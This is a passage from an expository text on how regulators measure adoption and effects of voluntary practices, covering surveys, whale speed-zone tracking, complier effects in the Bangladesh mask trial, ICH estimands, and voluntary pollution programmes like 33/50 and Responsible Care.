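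When Penn State repeated the survey in four counties in 2020, the response rate fell to 12 percent, from 34 percent in 2016. Royer, Cook and colleagues (2021) report 1,794 replies to about 15,000 questionnaires in *An Analysis of the 2020 Pennsylvania Farm Conservation Practices Inventory*. The pandemic probably deterred some farmers. The mailing list also came from land records instead of the university's contacts with farmers, as it had in 2016, so the 2020 list may have included owners who did not farm. The advisers meant to visit a tenth of the respondents but managed only 124, because many farmers were unreachable or unwilling. If unwilling farmers use a practice less than others do, an audit that began as a random sample will overstate adoption.

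### Sales records and published documents

Sales records show what people bought, which may not be what they use. A supplier's total for fence wire includes wire for property lines and wire that replaced an old fence, and it leaves out second-hand wire. Sales records work better as an upper limit on adoption. If a practice needs a device that nobody can make at home, and suppliers have sold only 300 of them, a survey in which 600 farmers claim to use one must be wrong. Sales records rarely show coverage, because a regulator who knows the total sold may not know whether the largest polluters were the buyers.

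Where the actors are companies, researchers can list practices, read what each company has published and score it, as some groups do with AI companies' safety disclosures. The scores reflect what companies put in writing, which may differ from what they do. A company may publish a policy that its staff ignore, or follow a practice without mentioning it, and once companies know the scoring criteria they can write to match them. Having two people score separately can show how much the scores depend on judgement, but not whether staff follow the policy.

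Companies that don't mention a practice are the hardest to score. Suppose 8 of 20 companies describe a practice, 2 say they do not use it and 10 don't mention it. If scorers count the silent companies as non-users, adoption is 40 percent. If they leave those companies out, it is 80 percent. A regulator should ask for both figures, since the gap between them shows how much is unknown.

### Tracking ships

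Remote tracking avoids faulty memory and missing replies, but the result still depends on how analysts define use of the practice. Vessel collisions are a leading cause of the North Atlantic right whale's decline. Since 2008 a US rule has required most vessels 65 feet or longer to keep to 10 knots in certain areas and seasons. Outside those areas, regulators declare temporary zones where they detect whales and ask ships to slow down or go around. According to the Marine Mammal Commission (2026), a federal advisory agency, a zone used to require three whales together, but since 2020 a single call picked up by underwater microphones has been enough. Large ships broadcast their position and speed by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), so analysts can check almost every passage.

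The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which runs the scheme, found that the mandatory areas worked fairly well. NOAA Fisheries (2020) put compliance there at 81 percent in 2018–2019, though it was below 25 percent for the largest commercial vessels outside four southeastern ports. Cooperation was much lower in the voluntary zones. The conservation group Oceana (2023) reached a much bleaker result from ship tracks between November 2020 and July 2022, finding high percentages of vessels speeding in both kinds of zone. WorkBoat's *Speeding ships and whales* quotes its figures as 84 percent in mandatory zones and 82 percent in voluntary ones.

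NOAA's count shows far more ships slowing down when they must than when they are asked to, but the figures WorkBoat quotes show the mandate making almost no difference.

Some of the disagreement may come from the different years, and some probably comes from how each side defined speeding. In an earlier analysis, of 2017 to 2020, Oceana counted a vessel as speeding if it exceeded 10 knots at any point in a zone. A ship that averages 9.5 knots and briefly touches 10.2 then counts the same as one that crosses at 20. This test also counts more ships as speeding in long zones than in short ones, because ships have more time to drift over the limit. A test based on average speed can miss dangerous speeds, since a ship could go fast near the whales and slowly through the rest of the zone. Regulators could judge the danger to whales better from the share of all distance travelled above 10 knots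 and how much ships exceeded that speed.

The 82 percent figure was also only a regional average. Oceana's summary gives it for the Southern States, the region with the worst cooperation in voluntary zones. In the Mid-Atlantic, the best region, 58 to 70 percent of vessels were speeding, so the average for the whole coast must have been below 82 percent.

AIS tracking misses boats without transmitters, most of which are small. NOAA Fisheries' *North Atlantic Right Whale Speed Zone Dashboard* lists portable radar among its enforcement tools for this reason, and warns that vessels of any size can strike a whale. A count that covers nearly every large ship may still miss much of the traffic.

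After its assessment, NOAA Fisheries proposed the *Amendments to the North Atlantic Right Whale Vessel Strike Reduction Rule* in 2022, which would have extended the speed limit to most vessels between 35 and 65 feet long and created a framework for mandatory limits in temporary zones. NOAA withdrew the proposal in January 2025, and the Marine Mammal Commission still describes compliance in the temporary zones as voluntary.

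## Measuring a practice's effect when only some comply

A regulator that knows how many firms use a practice still needs to know how much it helps them. Comparing users with non-users is unreliable because firms that choose a safety practice are often more careful in other ways. A fairer test promotes the practice to randomly chosen firms and not to the rest. However, some firms will ignore the promotion, and some that didn't receive it will use the practice anyway.

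A trial that offers or promotes a practice can estimate two effects. The intention-to-treat effect is the average effect of the offer or promotion on the whole group, whether or not its members take up the practice. The complier effect is the average effect of the practice on those who take it up because of the offer or promotion.

### From one effect to the other

Suppose a regulator promotes a practice to a random half of the firms in a large industry. In that half, 50 percent of firms use the practice, compared with 20 percent in the other half. Over the next year, 8.5 of every 100 firms in the first half have an incident, compared with 10 of every 100 in the other. The intention-to-treat effect is 1.5 fewer firms with an incident per 100.

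Random choice gives the two halves the same mix of firms. In each, 20 firms in every 100 would use the practice with or without promotion, 50 would refuse it either way, and 30 would take it up only if the regulator promoted it. Mody, Filiatreau and colleagues (2023), in *Instrumental variables for implementation science*, call these always-takers, never-takers and compliers. Promotion changes nothing for the first two groups, so the 30 compliers must account for the whole fall of 1.5 incidents. That is 5 fewer incidents per 100 compliers. In general:

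intention-to-treat effect = rise in use × complier effect

complier effect = intention-to-treat effect ÷ rise in use

The incidents might break down like this:

| Type of firm | Firms per 100 | Incidents without promotion | Incidents with promotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-takers | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| Compliers | 30 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Never-takers | 50 | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 100 | 10 | 8.5 |

The regulator can work out this table without knowing which firms are compliers. Every non-user in the promoted half is a never-taker, and every user in the unpromoted half is an always-taker, so the regulator can observe both groups' incident rates. Subtracting these groups' incidents from each half's total leaves the compliers' incidents. The compliers' rate is 10 per 100 in the unpromoted half and 5 per 100 in the promoted half, so the practice has an efficacy of 50 percent for them.

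If the regulator had compared users with non-users in the promoted half, it would have found 5 incidents per 100 users and 12 per 100 non-users. The gap of 7 overstates the true effect of 5, because the never-takers were more dangerous to begin with.

### What the division assumes

Mody and colleagues set out the conditions under which the division works. One is that the offer is made at random. If inspectors had promoted the practice to the firms they thought most willing, the two groups would have differed from the start.

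Another assumption is that the offer affects incidents only by changing use of the practice. Suppose the inspectors' visits also prompted firms to repair unrelated equipment, and those repairs prevented 0.5 of the 1.5 incidents. The practice itself then prevented only one, and the complier effect is 3.3 per 100 instead of 5. The incident figures would be the same in both cases, so a trial should also record what else firms changed.

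The division also assumes that the offer leads no firm to drop the practice. Suppose that, in every 100 firms, 35 took up the practice and 5 dropped it because they resented the campaign. Use would rise by 30 points. If the practice prevented 5 incidents per 100 firms among those that joined but 10 per 100 among those that left, total incidents would fall by 1.25 per 100 firms, and the division would give 4.2 instead of the 5 prevented among firms that joined. The error disappears if the practice works equally well for both groups.

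Finally, promotion has to raise use substantially. If it raised use by only two percentage points, an error of 0.2 incidents per 100 firms in the intention-to-treat effect would become an error of 10 per 100 in the complier effect.

The intention-to-treat effect depends only on the first of these conditions, so a regulator can find out whether its campaign reduced incidents without asking any firm whether it uses the practice.

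### When nobody has measured use

To estimate the effect per user, the regulator needs to know how much use rose, and a rough estimate of the rise gives only a rough estimate of the effect. If the regulator knows only that use rose by between 15 and 60 points, the same fall of 1.5 incidents means that the practice prevented 10 incidents per 100 compliers if the rise was 15 points, but 2.5 if it was 60.

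Even when nobody has measured use, the complier effect can be bounded. Ura (2015), in *Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Mismeasured Endogenous Treatment*, showed that it must have the same sign as the intention-to-treat effect and be at least as large. The smallest possible value, 1.5 per 100, would mean that promotion led every firm to adopt the practice. The upper limit is much less useful. If each firm either has an incident or does not, the effect could be as high as 100 per 100, which would mean that promotion led only 1.5 percent of firms to adopt the practice and that all of them would have had an incident without it.

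An upper limit on adoption, such as one from sales records, can narrow the range. If at most 40 percent of the promoted firms could be using the practice, use cannot have risen by more than 40 points, so the complier effect is at least 3.75 per 100.

Firms' own reports are harder to use, because misreporting distorts the measured rise in use. Suppose that in both halves of the industry 20 percent of non-users say they use the practice and 5 percent of users say they do not. Reported use is then 35 percent without promotion and 57.5 percent with it. The reported rise is 22.5 points instead of 30, and dividing by it gives an effect of 6.7 instead of 5. Ura proved that dividing by the reported rise never understates the complier effect as long as the errors are unrelated to the offer. In *Inference on Local Average Treatment Effects for Misclassified Treatment* (2018), Yanagi found this kind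 of overstatement in estimates of the effect of schooling when people misreport their education.

Promotion may also change how people answer. If the campaign embarrassed non-users so much that 40 percent of them claimed to use the practice, reported use in the promoted half would be 67.5 percent, a rise of 32.5 points. The division would now give an effect of 4.6, which is too low. Ura found that when reporting errors can depend on the offer in any way, the reports add no information about the complier effect, leaving only the wide limits from the incident figures.

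Ban, Kédagni and Acerenza (2021), in *Local Average and Marginal Treatment Effects with a Misclassified Treatment*, use mask-wearing to show that errors can run both ways. Some people may claim to wear masks because of social pressure, and others may deny it for political reasons. They tighten the limits by assuming a maximum rate of misreporting, which researchers might get by checking answers against official records. For example, if reported use rose by 30 points and at most 5 percent of firms in each half answered wrongly, the true rise was between 20 and 40 points, and the complier effect is between 3.75 and 7.5 per 100. If the errors are also unrelated to promotion, the true rise was at least 30 points, so the effect is between 3.75 and 5 per 100.

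*LATE With Missing or Mismeasured Treatment* (Calvi, Lewbel and Tommasi, 2022) gives another approach, a way to correct the estimate that usually has less bias than the standard division when use is mismeasured.

### Why low uptake needs a much larger trial

A trial has to detect the intention-to-treat effect, which is proportional to the rise in use. If the rise in use halves, so does the effect, and the trial needs four times as many firms because that is what it takes to halve the margin of error.

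Suppose the practice prevents 5 incidents per 100 compliers, the usual incident rate is 10 per 100, and the regulator wants an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect at the standard 5 percent significance level.

| Rise in use | Fall in incidents per 100 firms | Firms needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 100 points | 5 | about 430 |
| 30 points | 1.5 | about 5,900 |
| 15 points | 0.75 | about 24,000 |

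Few industries have 48,000 firms. A regulator with fewer should spend heavily on promoting the practice, because doubling the rise in use improves the precision of the estimated effect as much as quadrupling the number of firms.

A trial with little uptake can show no effect even if the practice works well. Jason Abaluck, a Yale economist who helped lead a large trial of masks, suspects that earlier mask studies failed to increase mask-wearing. In the interview *A conversation with Jason Abaluck* (2024), he said the first question to ask about such a study is how much it increased mask-wearing.

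### Masks in Bangladeshi villages

*Impact of community masking on COVID-19* (Abaluck, Kwong and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial of 342,183 adults in 600 villages in rural Bangladesh. The researchers paired similar villages and chose one of each pair at random for mask promotion, while the other received nothing. The campaign started in waves from November 2020 and lasted eight weeks in each village. Staff gave every household free masks and handed out more at markets and mosques. They also stopped people without masks in public and asked them to wear one, while imams and other local leaders set an example.

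The team measured mask use by observation rather than self-report. In an April 2020 telephone survey, more than 80 percent of Bangladeshis said they wore masks, but observers at 1,441 public places that June saw only 26 percent wearing one, some of them improperly. In the trial, plain-clothes staff in markets, mosques and tea stalls and on main roads recorded who had a mask over both mouth and nose. They found that 13.3 percent of adults in the comparison villages and 42.3 percent in the promotion villages wore masks properly, a difference of about 29 points.

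Staff asked households about symptoms five and nine weeks into the campaign, then requested blood from everyone who had reported COVID-like symptoms. About 40 percent agreed. The main outcome was the share of people who both reported symptoms and tested positive for antibodies to the virus, which was 0.76 percent in the comparison villages and 0.68 percent in the promotion villages. After adjustment, the rate was 9.5 percent lower in the promotion villages, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.5 to 18.5 percent. The rate of reported symptoms, regardless of blood results, was 11.6 percent lower.

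The researchers had also randomly assigned promotion villages to receive surgical or cloth masks. People wore the two kinds about equally often, but in the laboratory the surgical masks filtered out 95 percent of particles and the cloth masks 37 percent. In surgical-mask villages the main outcome fell by 11 percent, and by 35 percent among people aged 60 and over. In cloth-mask villages it fell by 6 percent, too little to distinguish from no effect.

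The 9.5 percent is an intention-to-treat effect. Dividing it by the rise in use gives about 33 percent. Abaluck (2021) called this the "naïve linear" estimate for universal masking in *Jason Abaluck writes me about masks and the Bangladesh RCT study*, a letter published on the blog Marginal Revolution. Dividing both ends of the 95 percent range in the same way widens it to about 2 to 64 percent.

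The trial did not fully meet the condition that promotion affects infections only through mask use. The share of people keeping at least an arm's length from others rose from 24.1 to 29.2 percent. If distancing caused a third of the fall in infections, the estimate for masks would drop from 33 to 22 percent. Abaluck and colleagues think masks were the main cause, partly because distancing did not change in crowded mosques, where they judged the risk highest. But they acknowledge a problem with this argument, since women in rural Bangladesh seldom go to mosques and women's infections fell by as much as men's.

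Masks can also protect people who don't wear them, so the researchers chose whole villages at random. A trial that chose individuals would have shown only whether masks protect their wearers. Some of the benefit probably went to people whose own behaviour had not changed, so the 33 percent figure does not measure how well a mask protects its wearer.

### The dispute over the trial

The main published criticism concerns who was enrolled in the study. In *Re-analysis on the statistical sampling biases of a mask promotion trial* (2022), Chikina, Pegden and Recht point out that 1,086 people in the promotion villages and 1,106 in the comparison villages had symptoms and antibodies, a difference of only 20. The difference in rates was larger because the study had enrolled 170,497 people in the promotion villages and 156,938 in the comparison villages, an imbalance of about 9 percent. The staff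 who sought households' consent knew which villages would get masks, and they recorded households as absent 1.4 times as often in the comparison villages.

Abaluck had already answered an earlier version of Recht's argument. He wrote that raw counts don't account for the promotion villages having more people who could fall ill, and that the team had committed in advance to comparing rates. By that comparison, promotion prevented about 105 cases.

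Rates are the right measure if the two groups were alike, so the result depends on how healthy the people missing from the comparison villages were. Enrolling another 13,559 people there would have made the groups equal in size. If those people had fallen ill at the same rate as their neighbours, they would have added about 96 cases, and the estimated effect would not have changed. If none of them had fallen ill, the two groups' rates would have been almost the same. Chikina and colleagues concede that such a large difference between enrolled and missing people may be unlikely, but the missing people's true rate could lie between these two cases.

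They also found that the difference in enrolment was too large to attribute to chance, but the difference in the main outcome was not statistically significant when they compared villages pair by pair (p = 0.24). A similar test by Abaluck's team gave a two-sided p-value of 0.14. Reporting may also have biased the results, because only people who reported symptoms could give blood, and the campaign may have changed how readily people noticed or mentioned symptoms. Abaluck accepts that this is a real concern but says the bias could go either way.

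Observers saw mask use triple, so the evidence that promotion increased it is strong, but the evidence that promotion reduced infections is weaker. When a regulator converts the reduction in infections into an effect per user, any error in it grows about three and a half times. If enrolment or reporting bias produced three points of the 9.5 percent fall, the estimated effect of 33 percent per user would be about ten points too high.

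### What neither effect says about a mandate

A mandate would reach the never-takers, but a promotion trial does not measure how well the practice would work for them. In the example of the promoted industry, never-takers account for 6 of the remaining 8.5 incidents per 100 firms. If the practice never makes things worse, a mandate that they all obeyed could prevent anywhere from none to all 6. It would prevent 3 if the practice were 50 percent effective for them, as it is for compliers, but the effect may differ. Some never-takers may refuse because the practice does little at their sites. Others may refuse because they are careless, in which case it might help them most.

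Requiring a practice can also change how well people use it. Mody and colleagues compare the Bangladesh campaign with a hypothetical mask mandate. Promotion may lead people to wear masks correctly by persuading them that masks protect them and others, while people under a mandate may wear one only to satisfy the rule.

Complier effects sometimes carry over from one voluntary scheme to another. Mody and colleagues describe an analysis of several trials that invited randomly chosen people for colon cancer screening. The effect of an invitation on cancer rates varied with how many people accepted, but the estimated effect of actually being screened was very similar across trials. A regulator could reasonably use such an estimate to predict the result of another invitation scheme, but none of the trials showed what screening would do for people who ignore invitations.

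A regulator deciding how much credit to give a practice already in use wants to know how much it protects the always-takers, the firms that adopted it unprompted. A promotion trial cannot show this, because those firms use the practice in both halves of the trial. In the example, the 20 always-takers have one incident between them. They might have had two without the practice, or they might be careful firms that would have had only one anyway.

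Economists disagree about how useful the complier effect is. Ura cites Deaton, as well as Heckman and Urzúa, as cautious about interpreting it. Imbens, who helped develop the method, argues for reporting the complier effect alongside other estimates, because estimates for everyone require extra assumptions and can be less credible.

### How drug regulators make trials state the question

Drug regulators face the same problem when patients stop taking a medicine, switch to another or add a second one. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and drug companies write common technical standards for medicines, addressed it in the *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), known as E9(R1). The guideline took effect in the European Union in July 2020 (EMA, *ICH E9 (R1) addendum on estimands and sensitivity analysis in clinical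 trials*, 2020), and the US Food and Drug Administration issued it as guidance in May 2021.

Under the guideline, companies should define an estimand before they design a trial. An estimand is a precise description of the effect the trial is meant to estimate. It specifies the treatment and the alternative, the patients, the outcome and the summary figure used to compare the groups. It must also address intercurrent events, which happen after treatment starts and change what the results mean, such as a patient stopping the drug.

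ICH describes five ways of handling these events. If firms in a trial of a safety practice abandoned it halfway through, each would lead to a different question:

| ICH strategy | Question about the safety practice |
|---|---|
| Treatment policy | What is the effect of assigning firms to the practice, whether or not they keep it up? |
| Hypothetical | What would the effect have been if no firm had abandoned it? |
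| Composite | How many firms either had an incident or abandoned the practice? |
| While on treatment | What happened while firms were still using it? |
| Principal stratum | What is the effect on firms of the kind that would keep it up if assigned to it? |

The treatment policy strategy gives an intention-to-treat effect. The principal stratum strategy gives an effect, like the complier effect, for a subgroup defined by how its members would behave. ICH warns that estimating this effect usually takes strong assumptions. It adds that comparing the patients who kept to their treatment in each group does not avoid those assumptions, because they may be different kinds of patient. ICH also says that a drug's effect on patients who could tolerate it does not show what would happen if everyone could continue taking it. A regulator planning a mandate should be equally careful about applying an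 effect measured on willing firms to all firms.

ICH does not treat the intention-to-treat effect as right for every question, although it says regulators may find a treatment policy estimate more acceptable when they cannot reliably estimate a more relevant effect. Companies have to choose the main estimand in the trial protocol, along with the method of estimating it and tests of how far the result depends on the method's assumptions. Choosing in advance makes it harder to pick the most flattering effect once the results are in. After the trial, companies should report how many intercurrent events of each kind occurred and when.

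The framework still leaves room for disagreement. In December 2025, Fletcher, Wright and colleagues published *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* on behalf of a working group sponsored by European industry and statistical bodies. The paper listed topics that still needed clarification.

A regulator could ask for the same information about any voluntary practice. A clear summary of the Bangladesh trial would be that promoting masks to whole villages raised proper use by 29 percentage points and lowered the rate of symptomatic infection by an estimated 9.5 percent over about two months. If the summary left out the increase in use, readers could easily mistake the 9.5 percent reduction for the effect of wearing a mask.

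## Who volunteers, and what the threat of a rule does

Regulators usually open a voluntary programme to everyone rather than run a randomised trial. Evaluators later compare the firms that joined with those that did not. But the firms chose their own group, so the two groups probably differed before the programme began. Economists call this self-selection, and it can bias the comparison in either direction.

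Suppose 20 of 100 similar factories join a programme to cut a pollutant. Factories that were already replacing old equipment may join because they can keep the promise without doing anything extra. Factories with poor records may join because they need advice or want membership to protect them from scrutiny.

| Who joins | Members' cut without the programme | Cut the programme adds | Members' total cut | Non-members' cut | Apparent effect |
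|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factories already replacing equipment | 30% | 0 | 30% | 10% | 20 points better |
| Factories with poor records | 0 | 8% | 8% | 10% | 2 points worse |

A useless programme can look excellent, and one that cuts its members' emissions by 8 percent can look harmful.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, explain how membership protects a firm from blame. Outsiders who cannot see how much each firm pollutes may treat all members alike, and after an accident a firm can point to its membership as evidence that it followed common practice.

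A voluntary programme may add nothing even if every member keeps its promise. Brouhle, Griffiths and Wolverton (2007), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of EPA Voluntary Programs*, mention a pledge by German industry to cut its energy use by 20 percent by 2005, or 1.3 percent a year. But the industry had already cut its emissions by 2.3 percent a year between 1970 and 1993.

### The 33/50 programme

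The EPA launched its first voluntary programme, 33/50, in 1991. It was named after its targets of cutting national releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33 percent by 1992 and 50 percent by 1995. The agency invited about 8,100 companies. Only about 1,300 of them, or 16 percent, agreed to take part, but they had produced more than 60 percent of the 1988 emissions. Members did not have to set a numerical target and faced no penalty for dropping out. The EPA offered them publicity, certificates and a chance to learn from one another. It reported that the country reached the 50 percent target in 1994, a year early.

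Counting reductions from 1988 made the programme look more successful than it was. Brouhle and colleagues cite a 1994 report by Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office, which found that 40 percent of the reductions the EPA counted as progress happened before the programme existed and 25 percent came from companies that never joined. Some reductions may fall into both groups, so members' cuts after the launch made up between 35 and 60 percent of the total. Members might have made some of those cuts without the programme.

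Economists disagree about how much the programme added. They have estimated its effect using the Toxics Release Inventory, a public database to which US factories must report their toxic emissions. Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, studied chemical firms and, after correcting for self-selection, found that joining led to a statistically significant fall in toxic releases between 1991 and 1993. Joining also lowered firms' current return on investment but raised their expected long-run profits.

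Vidovic and Neha Khanna (2011), in *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick Effective?*, studied only companies that had joined. (Madhu Khanna, who worked with Damon, is a different researcher.) The EPA treated a whole company as a participant even if only one of its plants took part, but some plants had told the agency of their own commitment. Vidovic and Khanna compared those plants with others owned by participating companies, in a sample of 2,034 plants and 197 companies. Emissions fell over the period, but a plant's commitment was not associated with the fall.

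Bi and Khanna (2012), in *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, also used data on individual plants but reached the opposite conclusion. They found that participating plants cut their releases significantly faster than non-participants between 1988 and 1995. The effect shrank when they used company-level records instead, as one would expect if many uncommitted plants are listed as participants in company records.

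The two plant-level studies used different comparison groups. According to Vidovic and Khanna, an earlier version of Bi and Khanna's analysis compared committed plants with all others, including those of companies that never joined. Both results could therefore be right if participating companies cut emissions at all their plants, committed or not. But they could have done so because their pledges worked, or because companies that were already improving were the ones that joined. The regulator should give the programme credit only in the first case, and comparing plants within participating companies cannot distinguish the two.

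Members may also have received lighter scrutiny in return for joining. The EPA said that participation was "enforcement neutral", so members would get no relief from normal inspections. Innes and Sam (2008) found evidence that regulators did relax their scrutiny of members and that firms had joined expecting this. They also found that the programme reduced pollution. If they are right, the programme was less purely voluntary than it looked, and it led regulators to give up some inspections.

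### Responsible Care

The chemical industry's programme, Responsible Care, has a worse record on pollution. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main US trade body, created it in 1989. Public opinion of the industry had fallen sharply during the 1980s, when an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The association required all its members to adopt the programme's codes, which contained more than 100 management practices but set no emission levels. The pollution code asked for ongoing cuts in waste, and King and Lenox note that a firm could meet it by phasing out a solvent or by using less office paper. Firms graded their own progress each year without any required outside check, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

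King and Lenox studied 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted emissions by toxicity and compared each plant's total with the level expected for its size and line of business. Firms with high emissions for their sector were more likely to be members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary program. Members then improved more slowly than non-members.

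The evidence that membership slowed improvement is weaker than it sounds, because the gap was no longer statistically significant when the researchers controlled for fixed differences between firms. That test relies on the few firms that joined or left during the period, so it could easily miss an effect. But none of their tests showed that members improved faster.

The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly 50 percent over the period. After 1990, non-members improved faster than before, while members improved at about the same rate. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped non-members more, perhaps by drawing campaigners' and customers' attention to them. If so, comparing members with non-members would understate what the programme achieved.

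Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) dealt with self-selection more directly in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, a study of 3,278 plants and 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier version, explains the method with Dow Chemical as an example. If local regulators press Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, Dow has more reason to join Responsible Care, because it will have to do some of the work anyway. Joining makes Dow's Louisiana plant a member too, although nothing has changed in Louisiana. Pressure on the New Jersey plant can therefore serve the same purpose as a random offer in a promotion trial. Like a complier effect, the estimate describes the plants whose membership depends on that kind of pressure.

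Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an estimated 15.9 percent compared with equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the increase was equivalent to losing roughly four years of progress. The earlier version, which used a smaller sample, gave increases of 7 to 9 percent in some calculations and no reduction in any of the main ones.

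The method assumes that pressure in New Jersey affects pollution in Louisiana only through membership. That assumption would fail if Dow used a cleaner process from New Jersey in both places, which would make membership look better than it is. If Dow moved its dirtiest production from New Jersey to Louisiana, membership would look worse than it is. The 15.9 percent figure is therefore less certain than the overall result that two quite different studies found no evidence that membership reduces pollution.

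The programme seems to have done better on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, used a similar method on 2,963 plants and concluded that membership improved safety. One possible reason is that an explosion can destroy the firm's own plant, while much of the harm from routine emissions falls on other people. A regulator should not assume that a programme that works for one hazard will work for another, even when the same firms run it.

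### What outside certification changed

In 2002 the trade association, by then called the American Chemistry Council, announced that independent auditors would have to certify its members. The requirement began in 2005, and every member had to complete an audit by the end of 2007.

Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013), in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, used data from 1995 to 2010 to compare the change in members' emissions after 2005 with the change at other chemical plants. This method removes any fixed difference between the groups, so it does not matter that members were dirtier to begin with. In these preliminary results, emissions fell in both groups, but certification produced no statistically significant change in how fast members' emissions fell.

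The auditors may have been checking the wrong thing. They certify that a firm has a system for setting environmental goals and reviewing progress, but a firm with an excellent system can still set unambitious goals. The programme also had less left to add, because by 2002 laws and regulations covered 75 percent of the original Responsible Care activities, up from 13 percent in 1988.

Certification of this kind has had better results elsewhere. Vidovic and colleagues describe several studies of ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management that also relies on outside auditors. The two studies they judge most systematic both found that certified plants cut pollution more than uncertified ones.

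The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Voluntary Environmental Programs More Effective?* (2024), a meta-analysis of 103 studies of 23 programmes. It found that how much members improved depended on the programme's governance, meaning the rigour of its internal rules and checks. This would explain why studies of individual programmes disagree so often. Self-selection could still account for part of the pattern, because firms that expect to fail an audit have a reason to avoid programmes that require one.

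Stricter terms can also reduce membership. *Why Do Firms Participate in Voluntary Environmental Programs?* (Tashman, Flankova and colleagues, 2021) describes a trade-off for firms, in which stringency affects a programme's effectiveness and legitimacy but also the cost of joining. Suppose a lax programme covers 60 percent of an industry's emissions and cuts those emissions by 5 percent, while a strict one covers 20 percent and cuts them by 30 percent. The strict programme reduces the industry's total emissions by 6 percent and the lax one by 3 percent, although the lax one covers three times as much.

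Judging a voluntary programme's effect requires a comparison group, even when outsiders audit its members. In its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers 2024*, the American Chemistry Council reported that nearly 1,200 facilities undergo third-party audits. Since 2017 members' sulphur oxide emissions had fallen by 45 percent, while hazardous air pollutants had risen by 2 percent. Without figures for non-members, regulators cannot tell how much of either change was due to the programme.

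### Volunteering to head off a rule

Some firms volunteer because they expect a rule if they don't. Suppose a rule would cost an industry $100 million and has a 40 percent chance of passing. The expected cost is $40 million, so the industry should be willing to spend up to that much on a voluntary deal that removes the threat.

If a rule would cost an industry $100 million and has a 40 percent chance of being adopted, the industry would be willing to spend up to $40 million to avoid it. Firms that choose their own methods can often make the same cuts for less, say $70 million. If costs rise in proportion to the cuts, $40 million then buys 57 percent of the cuts. A regulator that waits for the rule gets 40 percent of them on average, so a deal for anything between 40 and 57 percent is better for both sides. If the chance of the rule rose to 70 percent, the industry would be willing to make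 all the cuts.

*Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) uses an economic model of a bargain in which the amount of pollution firms agree to cut depends on how likely legislation is. A count taken while the threat of legislation is strong may therefore overstate how many firms will use the practice once lawmakers lose interest.

The example treats the industry as a single decision-maker, but each firm would rather leave the work to others. Delmas and Keller (2005), in *Free riding in voluntary environmental programs*, define free riding as one firm benefiting from another's actions without sharing the costs. A rule usually applies to the whole industry, so if some firms' voluntary efforts prevent one, the firms that did nothing escape it too.

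A voluntary deal can survive free riding. Suppose ten identical firms each face a tax of $10 million unless the industry meets a target, and the work needed to meet it costs $24 million however many firms share it. If four firms share the work, each pays $6 million. One of them can safely quit, because the other three would rather pay $8 million each than face the tax. If another firm quit, the last two would have to pay $12 million each, so they would give up and all ten firms would pay the tax. The deal is therefore stable when three firms share the work and the other seven pay nothing, because it would collapse if any of the three left.

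Dawson and Segerson, in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, found the same pattern in a fuller model. Some firms take part despite the free riders, and the industry as a whole prefers the agreement to the tax. But the agreement is not the cheapest way to cut pollution, because participants make expensive cuts while the other firms skip cheap ones. In the ten-firm example, a regulator that surveyed the industry would find only 30 percent adoption and might wrongly conclude that the agreement had failed.

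The result depends on each participant being essential. *Participation Incentives and the Design of Voluntary Agreements* considers benefits that grow with every firm that signs and that outsiders also enjoy. It concludes that voluntary agreements cannot emerge if outsiders gain as much as members, which makes the benefit a pure public good. A threat with no stated target is probably closer to this case, because no firm can tell whether its own effort will make the difference.

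### Evidence that the threat matters

The EPA's Strategic Goals Program for metal finishers shows how the threat of a rule can work when a voluntary programme does not. The agency proposed strict new limits on wastewater from the metal industry in 1995. The voluntary programme followed in 1998, and about 550 plants had joined by 2002. Their pledges included halving the metals they released to air and water and cutting releases of organic chemicals by 90 percent, both from 1992 levels.

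Brouhle and colleagues found no robust evidence that joining reduced a plant's emissions. But their measure of the regulatory threat was correlated with emission cuts among both members and non-members. The threat may not have caused these cuts, since places where it was stronger may have differed in other ways. Still, the correlation suggests a problem with every comparison between members and non-members. If a threat leads all firms to cut emissions by 20 percent, the comparison will not detect the cut.

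In 2003 the EPA exempted metal finishers from the final rule, and their trade association called the exemption "the achievement of a generation". An agency that drops a rule because firms are already using a practice may remove their reason for using it. Suppose 60 percent of firms use a practice, but only 25 percent would do so without the threat of a rule. If the agency drops the rule because of the 60 percent figure, adoption could fall to 25 percent. A survey taken while the threat lasts cannot distinguish firms that would continue from those that would stop, since both would truthfully say that they use the practice.

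If the threat of a rule fades, how far adoption falls depends on what the practice costs to continue. A farmer who fenced a stream to avoid a rule is unlikely to pull the fence down, but one who planted cover crops to avoid a rule could stop the next autumn. A regulator can therefore more safely give lasting credit for the fence than for the cover crops.

The regulator can also keep the threat of a rule in place, as Virginia does with its dormant fencing rule. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, has reasoned that people have a reason to keep their conservation promises while a species could still be listed as endangered. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations sets safety standards for its members in the US nuclear industry. King and Lenox cite research by Joseph Rees that judged it highly successful, partly because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission backed it. The institute twice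 gave the commission its assessment of a member, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. Nuclear operators are also few and face less competition than chemical firms, so the threat may not fully explain the institute's success.

### Programmes with no mandate behind them

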